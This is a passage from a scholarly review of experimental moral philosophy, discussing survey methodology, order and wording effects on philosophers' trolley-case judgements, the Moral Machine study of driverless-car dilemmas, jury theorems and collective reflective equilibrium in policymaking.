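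Kauppinen also argues that divided results are uninformative. If every answer revealed the participant's concept, the 85% and the 15% would have different concepts of moral judgement and wouldn't really be disagreeing, though they seem to be. If the answers don't reveal people's concepts, there is no point in collecting them. But each answer could be fallible evidence of a shared concept. The majority would usually be right if people made mistakes independently and were right more often than not, but Kauppinen's stronger point is that they may all make the same mistake.

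Conversation can distort judgements too, and Kauppinen admits that a questioner may lead people towards an answer. Students in the incest interviews dropped reasons they still believed, so Kauppinen's method would need some safeguard against people doing the same.

Kauppinen's argument also applies only partly to ethics. Two people can understand the word "wrong" equally well and still disagree about pushing the stranger, so competence with the concept wouldn't settle whose intuition to trust. *Consequentialist Demands, Intuitions and Experimental Methodology* makes the related objection that he treats intuitions as getting their authority from mastery of concepts, when they might get it another way. His requirements of careful thought and freedom from misleading cues are easier to apply to moral cases.

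### What participants think the question means

The philosopher Simon Cullen shares Kauppinen's worry about pragmatic cues but thinks experiments can measure their influence. He treats a survey as a one-sided conversation, in which participants use everything on the page to work out what the researcher wants to know. In a study he cites, the psychologist Norbert Schwarz asked people how successful they had been in life. On a scale from 0 to 10, 34% chose a number below the midpoint, but only 13% did on a scale from −5 to 5. Both scales used the label "not at all successful", but participants seem to have read a negative number as outright failure rather than a lack of notable success.

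Cullen applied this idea to surveys about knowledge. In one story, Bob believes that his friend Jill drives an American car because she has long driven a Buick. Bob is unaware that the Buick was stolen and that Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. Earlier researchers had asked whether Bob "really knows" that Jill drives an American car or "only believes" it. Cullen repeated their question and got nearly the same result, with 29% choosing "really knows". When he asked simply whether Bob knows, 42% said yes.

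The change had a larger effect in a story about Charles. A falling rock has altered his brain so that his temperature estimates are always right, though he doesn't know this. Only 28% said that Charles "really knows" the temperature, but 57% said that he "knows" it. "Really" seems to set a higher standard for knowledge, so someone could give different answers to the two questions without changing their mind about Charles.

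Cullen then looked at other researchers' finding that people were more willing to credit Charles with knowledge after reading about Dave, who gets a "special feeling" about coin tosses and is right half the time. Cullen suspected that participants thought they were supposed to compare the two men. He told a new group that he was trying out two questions for a survey and asked them to consider each one independently. On a five-point scale, the average answer about Charles was 2.58 among 26 people who had read about Dave first and 2.50 among 24 who had not. The order effect seemed to have disappeared, though a modest one could easily go undetected in groups this small.

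These experiments are good evidence that people can give different answers because they read the question differently. They are weaker evidence about moral intuitions, since none of the questions was about morality and most of Cullen's own online participants were of high-school age. His account of the order effect also fits the trolley studies badly. Charles looked better after a comparison with Dave. If people compared the trolley cases in the same way, turning the trolley should look better after they have considered pushing a man, but participants judge it more harshly. They may be trying to be consistent, which could be a response to the survey or a real change in how they see the case.

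### Seemings and slow judgement

John Bengson holds that an intuition is a state in which something seems true to a person, while an answer is something the person does in response to a question. A participant may answer by guessing, following a hunch or reasoning from a principle, without anything seeming true to them. Variation in answers is therefore not by itself evidence that intuitions vary. Even a perfectly clear question would not solve this problem, because a participant can understand it and still answer from a theory rather than an intuition.

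Frances Kamm, a moral philosopher known for her intricate variations on trolley cases, thinks that people have to hold all the details of a complicated case in mind at once, which takes great concentration and which not everyone may be able to do. She thinks one person who examines their own judgements closely and looks for the principle behind them can achieve more than a survey. Kauppinen similarly says that getting a case right by one's own lights can take hard thinking and time. Neither is looking for the quick reactions that Haidt calls intuitions.

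Attention to a case's details plausibly helps. Someone who hasn't noticed that a man's body is used to stop the trolley in the loop case can hardly have an informed view of whether that matters. But training might also teach philosophers to see cases as their favourite theory describes them, and responses shaped this way would be weak evidence for that theory.

Kauppinen thinks philosophers can trust their own reflection because they have spent years using ordinary concepts and being corrected by other speakers. This is more reassuring about words like "red" than about the footbridge case, where nobody finds out that they gave the wrong answer. Without such feedback, practice could make philosophers more confident or consistent without making them more accurate.

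### How experimenters can respond

Experimenters can treat these objections as advice on design. They can ask comprehension questions, give people time to reflect, recruit trained philosophers and talk to participants. *Consequentialist Demands* points out that social scientists already use in-depth interviews and focus groups, so dialogue need not be an alternative to experiment. The interviews by Royzman and colleagues revealed reasons that a yes-or-no question would have missed.

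*A Defense of Intuitions* (2008) distinguishes moderate experimentalists, who think experiments can complement the use of intuitions as evidence, from radical ones, who seem to want to replace it. Moderates could accept all of Kauppinen's conditions and try to come closer to meeting them. In *Experimental philosophy*, Woolfolk (2013) criticises the movement's reliance on self-report questionnaires and its treatment of measurement validity, but concludes that its future depends on better methods.

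No experiment will produce Kauppinen's ideal conditions, but philosophers don't work in them either. If philosophers claim that careful thought by trained people removes the faults found in surveys, experimenters can test that claim.

### Order effects in philosophers

The expertise defence holds that expertise makes moral intuitions more reliable, at least for professional philosophers. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) say that this defence works only if philosophers' intuitions are both different from other people's and better, meaning less likely to be influenced by irrelevant factors.

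Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, compared philosophers with two groups of non-philosophers. They varied the order of trolley cases, cases about action and omission, and cases about moral luck, such as two equally drunk drivers, only one of whom kills somebody. The order affected the judgments of all three groups by about the same amount.

In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), Schwitzgebel reports a survey that ended by asking whether using a person's death as a means of saving others is better than, worse than or the same as killing someone as a side effect. Among philosophers who had read the switch case before the footbridge case, 62% said using the death was worse, compared with 46% of those who had read the footbridge case first. When the order of the moral luck cases pushed in the same direction as the order of the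 trolley cases, the difference grew to 70% against 28%. Among people with a PhD and a specialisation or competence in ethics, it was 62% against 29%.

Schwitzgebel suggests that part of philosophical skill is finding principles to justify judgements that have other causes. Fitting principles to judgements is also part of reflective equilibrium, so it is not a mistake in itself. The trouble is that the judgements had shifted with the order of the cases, and the principles seem to have shifted with them.

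A defender of expertise could say that these philosophers answered too quickly or did not know the cases well enough. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tried to test expertise under more favourable conditions. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated the switch case and a case of dropping or pushing a man, from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Half were in a reflection condition, with instructions to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering.

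The average rating of the switch case was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. Order also changed how many people gave both cases the same rating:

| Participants and cases | Same rating, switch case first | Same rating, switch case second |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who saw the switch and push cases | 24% | 45% |
| Everyone who saw the switch and trap-door cases | 46% | 70% |
| Philosophy professors specialising in ethics, either pair | 26% | 56% |
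| All other philosophers, either pair | 42% | 52% |

The larger effect among ethics specialists may be due to chance, since this comparison included only 99 of them and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. But there is no sign that specialising in ethics reduced the effect. Effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they had expertise on trolley problems, or a stable opinion about them before the study. These subgroup tests could have missed modest differences, but the comparison of all philosophers with non-philosophers was large enough to detect quite small ones.

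People in the reflection condition spent roughly twice as long on the trolley cases. Only 39% of them gave both cases the same rating, compared with 54% of the others. Reflection seems to have made people draw more distinctions, but the order effect was no smaller.

The same participants also read versions of the disease problem. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the text described deaths and 32% when it described people saved. The figures for non-philosophers were 83% and 43%. If people were reasonably taking "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200", the wording should have had the same effect in the second problem as in the first. Instead, their answers to the second problem shifted towards those encouraged by the wording of the first. This counts against that explanation, though it doesn't rule out every other sensible reading.

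The new study did not reproduce the 2012 finding that the order of cases affects whether philosophers endorse the principle of double effect. This time, 59% endorsed it when the switch case came first and 62% when it came second. However, the new study included other cases and asked half the participants to reflect, and only 66 philosophers both took part under conditions close to the original and were unfamiliar with that research. There is therefore stronger evidence that order affects philosophers' judgements about cases than that it affects the principles they endorse.

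Other tests have also counted against the expertise defence. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich found that whether a story was about "you" or someone else affected philosophers' judgements roughly as much as other people's, though in the opposite direction. The change of person may be morally relevant, as Demaree-Cotton argued about similar cases, but philosophers showed no special resistance to it. *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility* (2011) reports that personality traits predicted judgements about free will even among people with tested expertise in the subject.

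Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann discuss these findings in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, and suggest that the expertise defence may only give traditional philosophers time to find a better defence. In their own study, they tested expert ethicists and laypeople for five well-known biases. Some of the biases affected the ethicists too, but they did slightly better than laypeople in some cases. These results support the expertise defence a little, but much less than it needs.

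Critics of surveys can still reply that a philosopher who has just condemned pushing and can't find a relevant difference may rate turning the trolley as bad to be consistent, even if it still seems fine. On Bengson's view, the philosopher's answer would have changed without the intuition changing. Kamm could add that 15 seconds is a short time and that a PhD in philosophy doesn't make someone a careful judge of cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman themselves doubt that the order of two trolley cases would change Thomson's mind.

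Evidence about philosophers' work outside surveys is thin. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's post, the philosopher Michael Otsuka suggests that philosophers may approve of diverting the trolley in the loop case only because Thomson introduced it after the switch case. When Otsuka taught students the footbridge case first, most of those who raised their hands opposed diverting the trolley in a variant of the loop case. Schwitzgebel replies that he and Cushman took a preliminary look at published papers and found no strong relationship between the order of the cases and the author's conclusions.

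### Measuring intuitions by their features

If survey answers don't always express intuitions, researchers need a way to tell which ones do. In *How to Gauge Moral Intuitions?*, Attila Tanyi and Martin Bruder propose one. They define an intuition as a response that is immediate, not inferred from other beliefs, and stable. Stability includes surviving reflection, so they draw on both Haidt and Kauppinen.

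They planned a study of each feature, using the objection that consequentialism is too demanding. Consequentialism seems to require people to give up most of their money and personal projects to help those in need, and many philosophers think it is intuitively obvious that morality doesn't require so much.

| Feature | Why it matters | Planned test |
|---|---|---|
| Immediacy | A quick response is less likely to come from a theory | Limit the time for answering, or have participants memorise numbers while they judge |
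| Absence of inference | A judgement inferred from a theory can't be independent evidence for it | Have participants divide money between themselves and a charity, and use video software to detect signs of shame or embarrassment |
| Stability | A passing whim is poor evidence | Have participants think aloud, and encourage some of them to examine their first response |

Tanyi and Bruder accept that a quick judgement can still involve inference, since a utilitarian who has thought about charity for years could apply the theory in a second. They turn to emotions because, on one philosophical account, emotions resemble perceptions. A person can feel that something is shameful while believing that it isn't, just as they can know about a visual illusion and still see it. If someone's emotions match their moral judgement, Tanyi and Bruder take this as a sign that the judgement is intuitive.

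A survey of 1,001 German adults used a simpler version of the emotion test. In one of six scenarios, participants imagined choosing between building an orphanage in Africa and taking a job at home. The job's pay varied, as did how closely it matched the one they had always dreamed of. Participants said what morality required and how bad they would feel if they took the job. They expected to feel less bad when going to Africa meant giving up more, although the two kinds of sacrifice explained only about 1% and 2% of the variation. In every scenario, those who expected to feel less bad were more likely to deny that morality required the sacrifice, with correlations between −0.42 and −0.57.

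This doesn't show that the judgements were free of inference. Someone who reasons that they have no duty to go to Africa will probably expect to feel less guilty about staying at home, so the judgement could come first and the expected emotion second. The survey also recorded only participants' predictions of their emotions, so Bengson's gap between answers and mental states remains. Filming people's faces would avoid some of these problems, but a person can feel ashamed because of a conclusion they have just reached by reasoning.

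*Consequentialist Demands* revises the proposal by treating intuitions as seemings rather than beliefs and giving them seven features, including a distinctive feel and a power to motivate. It recommends combining several methods because no single one could identify an intuition. It also accepts that an intuition may appear spontaneously only after long reflection, which brings it closer to Kamm and Kauppinen. This makes tests of speed harder to interpret, because a time limit could prevent the intuition that researchers want to find.

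The revised paper acknowledges that emotion may adjust moral judgements rather than produce them, but replies that the research behind this claim is about judgements, while its proposal is about intuitions. The distinction may be fair, but it leaves little evidence for a link between emotions and intuitions. The proposed tests also do not directly examine the people who best distinguish seemings from beliefs, such as the utilitarians who approve of killing the surgeon's patient but admit that it still seems wrong.

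The tests could at least partly satisfy Kauppinen's demand for reflection, but they wouldn't provide the trained judge Kamm requires. Tanyi and Bruder also make stability part of the definition of an intuition. If a response that reverses within a week is not an intuition, no experiment could show that moral intuitions are unstable. Sinnott-Armstrong could restate the problem by saying that people often have responses that feel like intuitions but won't last, and that someone considering the footbridge case for the first time can't tell from the feeling whether theirs is one of these.

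## The case for giving collected public judgements moral weight

Even if survey answers rarely meet Kauppinen's conditions, they may deserve some weight. Governments have to write rules for organ transplants and driverless cars before philosophers agree about ethics, and the people who will live under those rules have opinions about them. Defenders of this view want researchers to collect people's judgements, screen out the least trustworthy ones, and count the rest as a reason for or against a policy. Few of them want to turn majority opinion straight into policy.

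### The Moral Machine

The largest collection of such judgements comes from the Moral Machine, a website that went online in 2016 and later hosted the 42-country trolley study. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

Visitors saw pictures of a driverless car whose brakes had failed and answered the question "What should the self-driving car do?" The car would kill one group of characters if it stayed on course and another if it swerved. Each group had one to five members, drawn from a cast of 20 that included a baby in a pushchair, a doctor, a homeless person and a cat.

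A session had 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random, and the other 12 included two on each of these contrasts:

- humans or pets
- more or fewer characters
- young or old
- women or men
- fit or overweight
- higher or lower social status

In each dilemma, the experiment also randomized which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether one of the groups was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. There were about 26 million possible dilemmas, so hardly anyone saw the same one twice.

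Because these features varied at random, the researchers could estimate the effect of one feature by averaging over the rest. For age, they subtracted the probability that visitors spared the older characters from the probability that they spared the younger ones. Other features, such as crossing illegally, were equally likely on either side and so cancelled out. The difference for age was 0.49. If *p* is the probability of sparing the young in a choice between young and old, then:

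*p* − (1 − *p*) = 0.49, so *p* = 0.745

Visitors spared the younger group about three times out of four, but this average doesn't show how the preference was distributed. Every visitor might have favoured the young in about three quarters of their choices, or about three quarters of visitors might have favoured them every time and the rest never.

Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer and the young over the old. They also tended to spare people who were crossing legally, people of higher status, fit people and women. They had weak preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course. They spared characters labelled as criminals less often than they spared dogs.

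Awad and colleagues then grouped 130 countries by how similar their preferences were and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, and the Eastern one includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence. The preference for the young was weakest in the East and strongest in the South. Southern countries also had unusually strong preferences for women and fit people, and a weaker preference for humans over pets.

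The researchers were fairly cautious about what should follow, writing that policymakers should know about public preferences but should not treat the data as "the final word on societal preferences". A German ethics commission had already ruled that cars must not distinguish between people by age. Awad and colleagues said that a government with such a rule would have to explain it and face a backlash when a car sacrificed a child, but they did not say the rule was wrong. Their closing remarks are bolder, describing machine ethics as a chance to decide "as a community" what is right and to build machines that "unerringly follow these moral preferences".

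### Evidence, a right to be heard, and public acceptance

People may want public judgements to count for any of three reasons. Many independent judgements may be evidence of what is right. People subject to a policy may have a claim to be heard when others make it. And a policy that the public rejects may fail. Awad and colleagues rely mostly on the need for acceptance, arguing that ethicists' work would be useless if citizens disliked the result and refused to use self-driving cars. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, appeal to the evidence that public judgements provide and to the public's right to a say.

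Only the argument from evidence treats intuitions as a guide to moral truth. Someone who thinks the public is usually wrong about ethics could still believe it has a right to be heard, or that politicians would be foolish to ignore it.

The three reasons also call for different data. Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, found that people's answers depended strongly on whether they judged as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer, and that they tended to protect themselves. A researcher who wants evidence of what is right should treat this self-protection as a distortion and prefer the observers' answers. If the answers count because people have a claim to be heard, passengers and pedestrians are entitled to press their own interests. A carmaker who wants to know what customers will accept most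 needs the passengers' answers.

Customers may reject a policy for self-driving cars that they think is right. Savulescu and colleagues describe earlier research by the Moral Machine group in which 76% of participants preferred cars that would save the most lives. But when participants rated how willing they were to buy different cars, on a scale out of 100, they gave 50 to a car that would protect them and their families and 19 to one that would sacrifice them.

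### When a majority is evidence

The argument from evidence has a mathematical basis in a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose three people independently answer a question that has one right and one wrong answer, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority is right if all three are right (0.6³ = 0.216) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), so its chance of being right is 64.8%. With 101 people the chance rises to about 98%, but if each person has only a 40% chance of being right, it falls to about 2%.

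A larger crowd does not help against an error that its members share. Suppose each person is right 70% of the time on three quarters of questions, but a common prejudice lowers this to 30% on the remaining quarter. Each person is still right 60% of the time overall, since 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60%. The majority does much worse than before:

| People | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared prejudice |
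|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 64% |
| 101 | 98% | 75% |
| Millions | Almost 100% | 75% |

About 70% of a large crowd chooses the wrong answer on questions where the prejudice operates, and about 70% chooses the right one on other questions. The majority is about the same size in both cases, so nobody can tell from its size whether the crowd is right.

Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that if every juror relies on the same evidence, adding jurors cannot make the verdict more trustworthy than that evidence. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann consider it more realistic to conclude that reliability increases with group size than to conclude that huge groups are infallible.

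The theorem also assumes that there is a right answer and that people choose it more often than not. Nobody can check the second assumption for moral questions without already knowing some of the answers. Many people could also plausibly share the same source of error. For example, Awad and colleagues found that visitors from countries with more economic inequality had a stronger preference for sparing high-status characters, and they suggest that everyday experience of inequality may influence people's moral preferences.

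Savulescu and colleagues think an intuition gains support if people in different cultures share it and nobody has shown it to be biased. Agreement across cultures makes local prejudice a less likely explanation, but it does less to rule out influences that affect all human beings. If Greene is right that people refuse to push the stranger because of an evolved aversion, a survey of millions is little better evidence about whether pushing is wrong than a survey of a few hundred.

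### Collective reflective equilibrium

To use public judgements without simply adopting public prejudices, Savulescu and colleagues propose a procedure that they call Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice. It adapts Rawls's method to policymaking:

1. Researchers screen the answers. They check that participants understood the question and had time to think, that the sample represents the population, and that the answers survive changes of order and wording. Where possible, they also compare what people say with what they do.
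2. Policymakers and their advisers compare the remaining judgements with the main ethical theories, principles and professional guidelines. A judgement gains support from each theory that agrees with it. They discard any judgement that most reasonable theories reject, however popular it is.
3. They work out a policy through discussion with ethicists, scientists, lawyers and members of the public. Citizens' juries may discuss the issues first.

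The theories stay as they are, unlike in Rawls's method, because the aim is to find a defensible policy while people still disagree about theory.

Savulescu and colleagues try this on preferences about driverless cars and one about disability from another survey. They consider a Kantian theory that forbids trading one person's rights for another's benefit, utilitarianism, and Rawls's contractualism. A contractualist asks which policy people would choose if they did not know which person in the situation they would be. If the choice is between saving five people and saving one, a policy of saving the five gives each of the six people a 5/6 chance of survival, while a coin toss gives them 1/2.

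| Public preference | Kantian | Utilitarian | Contractualist | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save more people | Opposes | Supports | Supports | Strong claim to shape policy |
| Save the young | Opposes | Supports | Supports if the age difference is large | Needs more deliberation |
| Save women | Opposes | Opposes | Opposes | Reject |
| Save people without disabilities | Opposes | Depends on the effect on wellbeing | May support for very severe disability | Needs more evidence |

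Public preferences have the most influence where moral theories conflict. On whether to save the greater number, the public agrees with two of the theories and disagrees with the third. In a survey that Savulescu and colleagues cite, 107 of 109 people would save five people over one, and the other two would toss a coin. On whether a person's sex should affect who is saved, the public preference conflicts with all three theories, so it has no effect.

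This is a reasonable way to stop a popular prejudice from becoming law, but the result depends on which theories the deliberators include. Philosophers may also have fitted their theories to intuitions that the public shares, as with the principle of double effect, so agreement between theory and intuition may be weaker evidence than it seems. Savulescu (2025), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, admits that it is not yet clear how to decide whether a theory or an intuition should give way.

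He also describes a scheme for allocating scarce ventilators that he developed with Dominic Wilkinson. Its compulsory first step favours patients whose chance of survival would rise most and who would need a ventilator for the shortest time. If nobody would survive without a ventilator, and one group has an 80% chance of surviving with one while another has a 20% chance, treating ten people from the first group saves eight lives and treating ten from the second saves two. They made this step compulsory partly because participants in the Moral Machine experiment strongly preferred saving more people. Savulescu acknowledges that they did not try to bring theory and public values into full agreement.

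Researchers in Singapore are now developing the method further. A national programme called Collective Reflective Equilibrium for Science Translation – Singapore (CREST-SG) is doing policy research on pandemics, precision medicine, healthy ageing and artificial intelligence, according to a job advertisement that Bauer (2026) posted on the Experimental Philosophy Blog.

### Preferences for equal treatment

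Screening can remove only the distortions that researchers think to look for. Savulescu and colleagues were fairly confident in the Moral Machine results because visitors who used only the pictures answered much like those who read the descriptions, and no demographic group reversed any of the nine preferences. But every visitor had to choose one group over the other, so these comparisons could not show whether the forced choice itself distorted the answers.

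Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that forcing people to choose had hidden a preference for equality. They questioned 2,352 people in roughly representative samples from the United States and Britain. Some had to say which group a car should save, while others could also say that it should treat both groups equally. When the groups were men and women, 87.7% of those who had to choose saved women, but 97.9% of those with the extra option wanted equal treatment. About 80% of the people with that option wanted the same for children and elderly people.

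In a reply to Bigman and Gray, Awad and colleagues objected that the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not. "Treat the lives of children and elderly people equally" sounds better than "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", though both describe the same policy. Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection in a second study, where the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Of 843 participants, 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore gender and 84.7% wanted them to ignore status. But 53.1% now wanted cars to favour people who obeyed the law, so the wording affected some answers.

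Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who had used sliders to show how much each feature should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Most of the strong preferences from the dilemmas reappeared, including the one for the young. Equality was the most common answer for gender and fitness, where the dilemmas had shown only weak preferences. The results clearly conflicted only on social status, where visitors had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but chose equality on the slider.

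The sliders started at positions based on each visitor's earlier choices, which may have discouraged people from moving them to the midpoint. Even so, both teams' results suggest that few people want cars to discriminate by sex or status, though they leave it unclear whether most people want cars to favour the young. A forced choice can reveal which feature tips someone's decision, but that person may not want the feature to affect the decision at all. As Bigman and Gray point out, a forced choice between black and white people might reveal racial bias without showing that anyone wants racist cars.

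Their study also addresses the complaint that the Moral Machine's visitors were mostly young, educated men who had chosen to take part. When forced to choose, people in Bigman and Gray's more representative samples gave much the same answers as the website's visitors. For Britain and the United States, the form of the question seems to have been a bigger problem than the sample. The sample remains a problem if the aim is to give everyone a say, because people who never found the website had none, even if they would have given the same answers.

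### Objections to using the answers as policy

In *The Immoral Machine*, Harris (2019) accuses the Moral Machine's creators of treating public agreement as moral permission to program cars that kill some people to save others. This overstates what they claimed, though their closing remarks give some grounds for the criticism. Savulescu and colleagues quote Harris as calling the research "useless" and arguing that a moral dilemma needs a solution based on reasons, whatever people prefer.

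Defenders of giving public judgements moral weight agree that preferences cannot settle moral questions, but reply that ethical theories conflict and also rest on intuitions. If policymakers consulted only philosophers, they would risk replacing the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few". The order and wording of cases affect philosophers' judgements too, so there is no obvious reason to consult their intuitions and ignore everyone else's.

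Jaques (2019) objects in *Why the moral machine is a monster* that an algorithm is a policy, and that a choice that seems right once may be unjust as a rule. This objection would apply even if every visitor answered every dilemma correctly. If all cars swerved away from children and towards elderly people, Jaques argues, old people could no longer safely cross a supermarket car park. If cars spared only pedestrians who crossed legally, the rule would amount to a death penalty for jaywalking.

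The car park example is exaggerated, since the rule would apply only when a car could not avoid hitting someone. But a small extra risk, repeated across millions of cars, could still be unfair to one group. Jaques adds that the dilemmas leave out the best options. A town could install guardrails, put crossings in better places and make it easier for cars and pedestrians to see each other.

Researchers could meet part of this objection by asking people about policies. Bigman and Gray, for example, asked 993 people which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as the number of people at risk, while the other's also depended on age, gender and status. Of the participants, 89.9% chose the first car. Such questions are closer to the decision a government has to make, but participants would still need to hear about the likely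 effects and the alternatives.

### Asking the same people ten times

Most surveys of this kind ask each person a question only once. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, instead asked people repeatedly which of two patients should receive a kidney. In the larger of their two studies, the patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain, their time on the waiting list and the number of elderly people who depended on them. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients and features rearranged to make the pairs harder to recognise. Of the 82 people who enrolled, 52 gave enough answers to be included.

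Three of the repeated pairs had an obvious answer, and people made their usual choice on them at least 99% of the time. On the three contested pairs they made their usual choice 86% to 88% of the time, so their answers were about as stable as answers to sacrificial dilemmas. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs. People took longer on average when they departed from their usual choice, so haste doesn't seem to explain the changes.

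The researchers also tested whether people wavered because the choice was close. For each person, they estimated how much weight each feature carried, using this model:

log(*P*(A) / *P*(B)) = Σ *β*ⱼ(*a*ⱼ − *b*ⱼ)

*P*(A) and *P*(B) are the probabilities that the person chooses patient A or patient B. The patients' values for feature *j* are *a*ⱼ and *b*ⱼ, and *β*ⱼ is the weight of that feature. If the two patients' weighted features add up to nearly the same total, the model predicts that each has close to a 50% chance of being chosen. On the contested pairs, people were more consistent when the totals were further apart, with a correlation of 0.43.

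Inconsistent answers do less damage to an average over many people than to software that tries to learn one person's values. If everyone departed from their usual answer at random 14% of the time, a real split of 60% to 40% would appear as about 57% to 43%. The majority would look smaller but would still be a majority. The problem is more serious for a tool meant to help a particular doctor allocate organs. Close cases reveal the most about how that doctor weighs age against waiting time, but a single answer is least reliable in those cases. Boerstler and colleagues think one survey may be enough when people have clear preferences or little is at stake, but that researchers should repeat difficult questions before using the answers in decisions like who gets a kidney.

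As in the disease problem, some people who change their answer may not be making a mistake, because they may think the two patients have equally strong claims. If the survey makes everyone choose one patient, researchers cannot distinguish these people from those who keep changing their minds. Letting people answer that the claims are equal would help, and if many did, a hospital would have some reason to draw lots.

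## What dilemma questions measure

Letting people say that two patients have equal claims would change what a kidney survey measures, and smaller changes to a question can do the same. Psychologists have asked whether pushing the stranger is appropriate, permissible or wrong, whether a bystander should do it, and whether participants would do it themselves. They usually score the answers to all these questions as either utilitarian or deontological. This makes sense only if the questions measure the same thing and those labels describe it accurately.

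### Permitted, required and willing

Participants in Greene's scanning studies judged whether each act was "appropriate". Kahane and Shackel (2010), in *Methodological Issues in the Neuroscience of Moral Judgement*, object that this word does not distinguish acts that morality permits from acts it requires. Utilitarians think the bystander has to push the stranger if that has the best consequences, while some deontologists think the bystander may either push or refuse. Both could call pushing appropriate. Kahane and Shackel suggest asking about both options, which would help because only people who think pushing is required should say that doing nothing is wrong.

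The question "Would you push him?" asks for a prediction rather than a moral judgement. In an experiment that Kahane and Shackel cite, participants judged the act wrong in 69% of their answers to dilemmas like the footbridge case and did not in the other 31%, but they said they would do it in only 8%.

The difference can also go the other way. In *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas* (2013), Tassy, Oullier and colleagues gave 240 students 15 moral dilemmas and asked both "Is it acceptable to…?" and "Would you…?" On average, students called the sacrifice acceptable 43% of the time and said they would make it 51% of the time, so some expected to do things they thought unacceptable. When the victim was a stranger, the figures were 50% and 58%. The gap reversed when the victim was a parent, sibling or child, with students calling the sacrifice acceptable 38%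 of the time and saying they would make it 30% of the time.

The choice of question can change which people seem to have unusual moral views. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* describes a study of 102 students, in which those with stronger psychopathic traits gave more utilitarian answers to "Would you…?" but not to "Is it acceptable to…?" A researcher who asked only the first question might have concluded that callous people judge sacrifices differently, though neither question shows what anyone would really do.

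Words that express moral disapproval seem easier to interchange. *Wording effects in moral judgments* (O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2010) analysed answers from 740 Mechanical Turk workers who read 15 short stories, including three trolley cases. Each worker rated every act with the same adjective ("wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy"), and half saw "morally" in front of it. On a nine-point scale, average disapproval ranged from 5.45 for "blameworthy" to 5.81 for "wrong". The order of the trolley cases made a bigger difference, with average disapproval of 3.73 when the switch case came first and 4.90 when it came last.

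O'Hara and colleagues conclude that researchers can compare studies that use different moral terms. Their results support this for "wrong" and "inappropriate", which had almost the same average rating. The support is weaker for "blameworthy". Among workers who read the switch case first and rated blame without the word "morally", ratings of the three trolley cases did not differ significantly. That is understandable, since a person can do something wrong without deserving much blame. The experiment did not include "should" or "would you", so it gives no reason to treat predictions about oneself as moral judgements.

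### Doubts about the stated facts

Greene and colleagues found that doubts about whether the stranger's body would stop the trolley explain little of the difference between people's answers to the switch and footbridge cases. Such doubts can still lead researchers to misclassify an individual's answer.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2026), in *The Decision Process Scale (DPS)*, point out that in real life, a man pushed off a footbridge might miss the track or fail to stop the trolley. Pushing him could also weaken the general norm against killing or make people afraid of footbridges. A utilitarian who took these risks seriously might refuse to push, but a researcher would score the refusal as deontological.

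Changing one word about how certain an outcome is can change people's answers. Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, review four experiments in which some participants read that an outcome "will" happen and others that it "might". With "might", participants' answers depended less on whether an act would do more good than harm, which is a reasonable response to uncertainty. But someone who reads "will" and privately thinks "might" would also seem to care less about consequences, even if they valued lives exactly as other participants did.

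Doubts about a dilemma's plausibility may affect what people say they would do more than what they find acceptable. In *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas*, Carron, Brigaud and colleagues (2024) gave 334 French students three dilemmas. Some read the usual stories, while others saw only the questions, which briefly described the sacrifice and its purpose. Reading the stories made students more willing to make the sacrifice but did not change how appropriate they thought it was. The increase in willingness was partly associated with finding the act more plausible. The researchers did not vary plausibility separately, so some students may have found the act plausible because they were already willing to do it.

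### Rankings that depend on the task

Framing experiments usually change the description or order of the cases, but Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024), in *Moral preference reversals*, changed the task. Their six studies, with 719 participants in total, compared killing a person directly to save many others with killing a person indirectly, through some intervening mechanism, to save a few.

Participants rated the direct killing as worse when they judged the acts separately, but rated the indirect killing as worse when they judged the acts together. This reversal occurred whether different people did the two tasks or the same people did both. A likely reason is that the number of lives saved is hard to evaluate alone. Someone who reads about only one act can see at once that the killing is direct, but has nothing to compare the number with.

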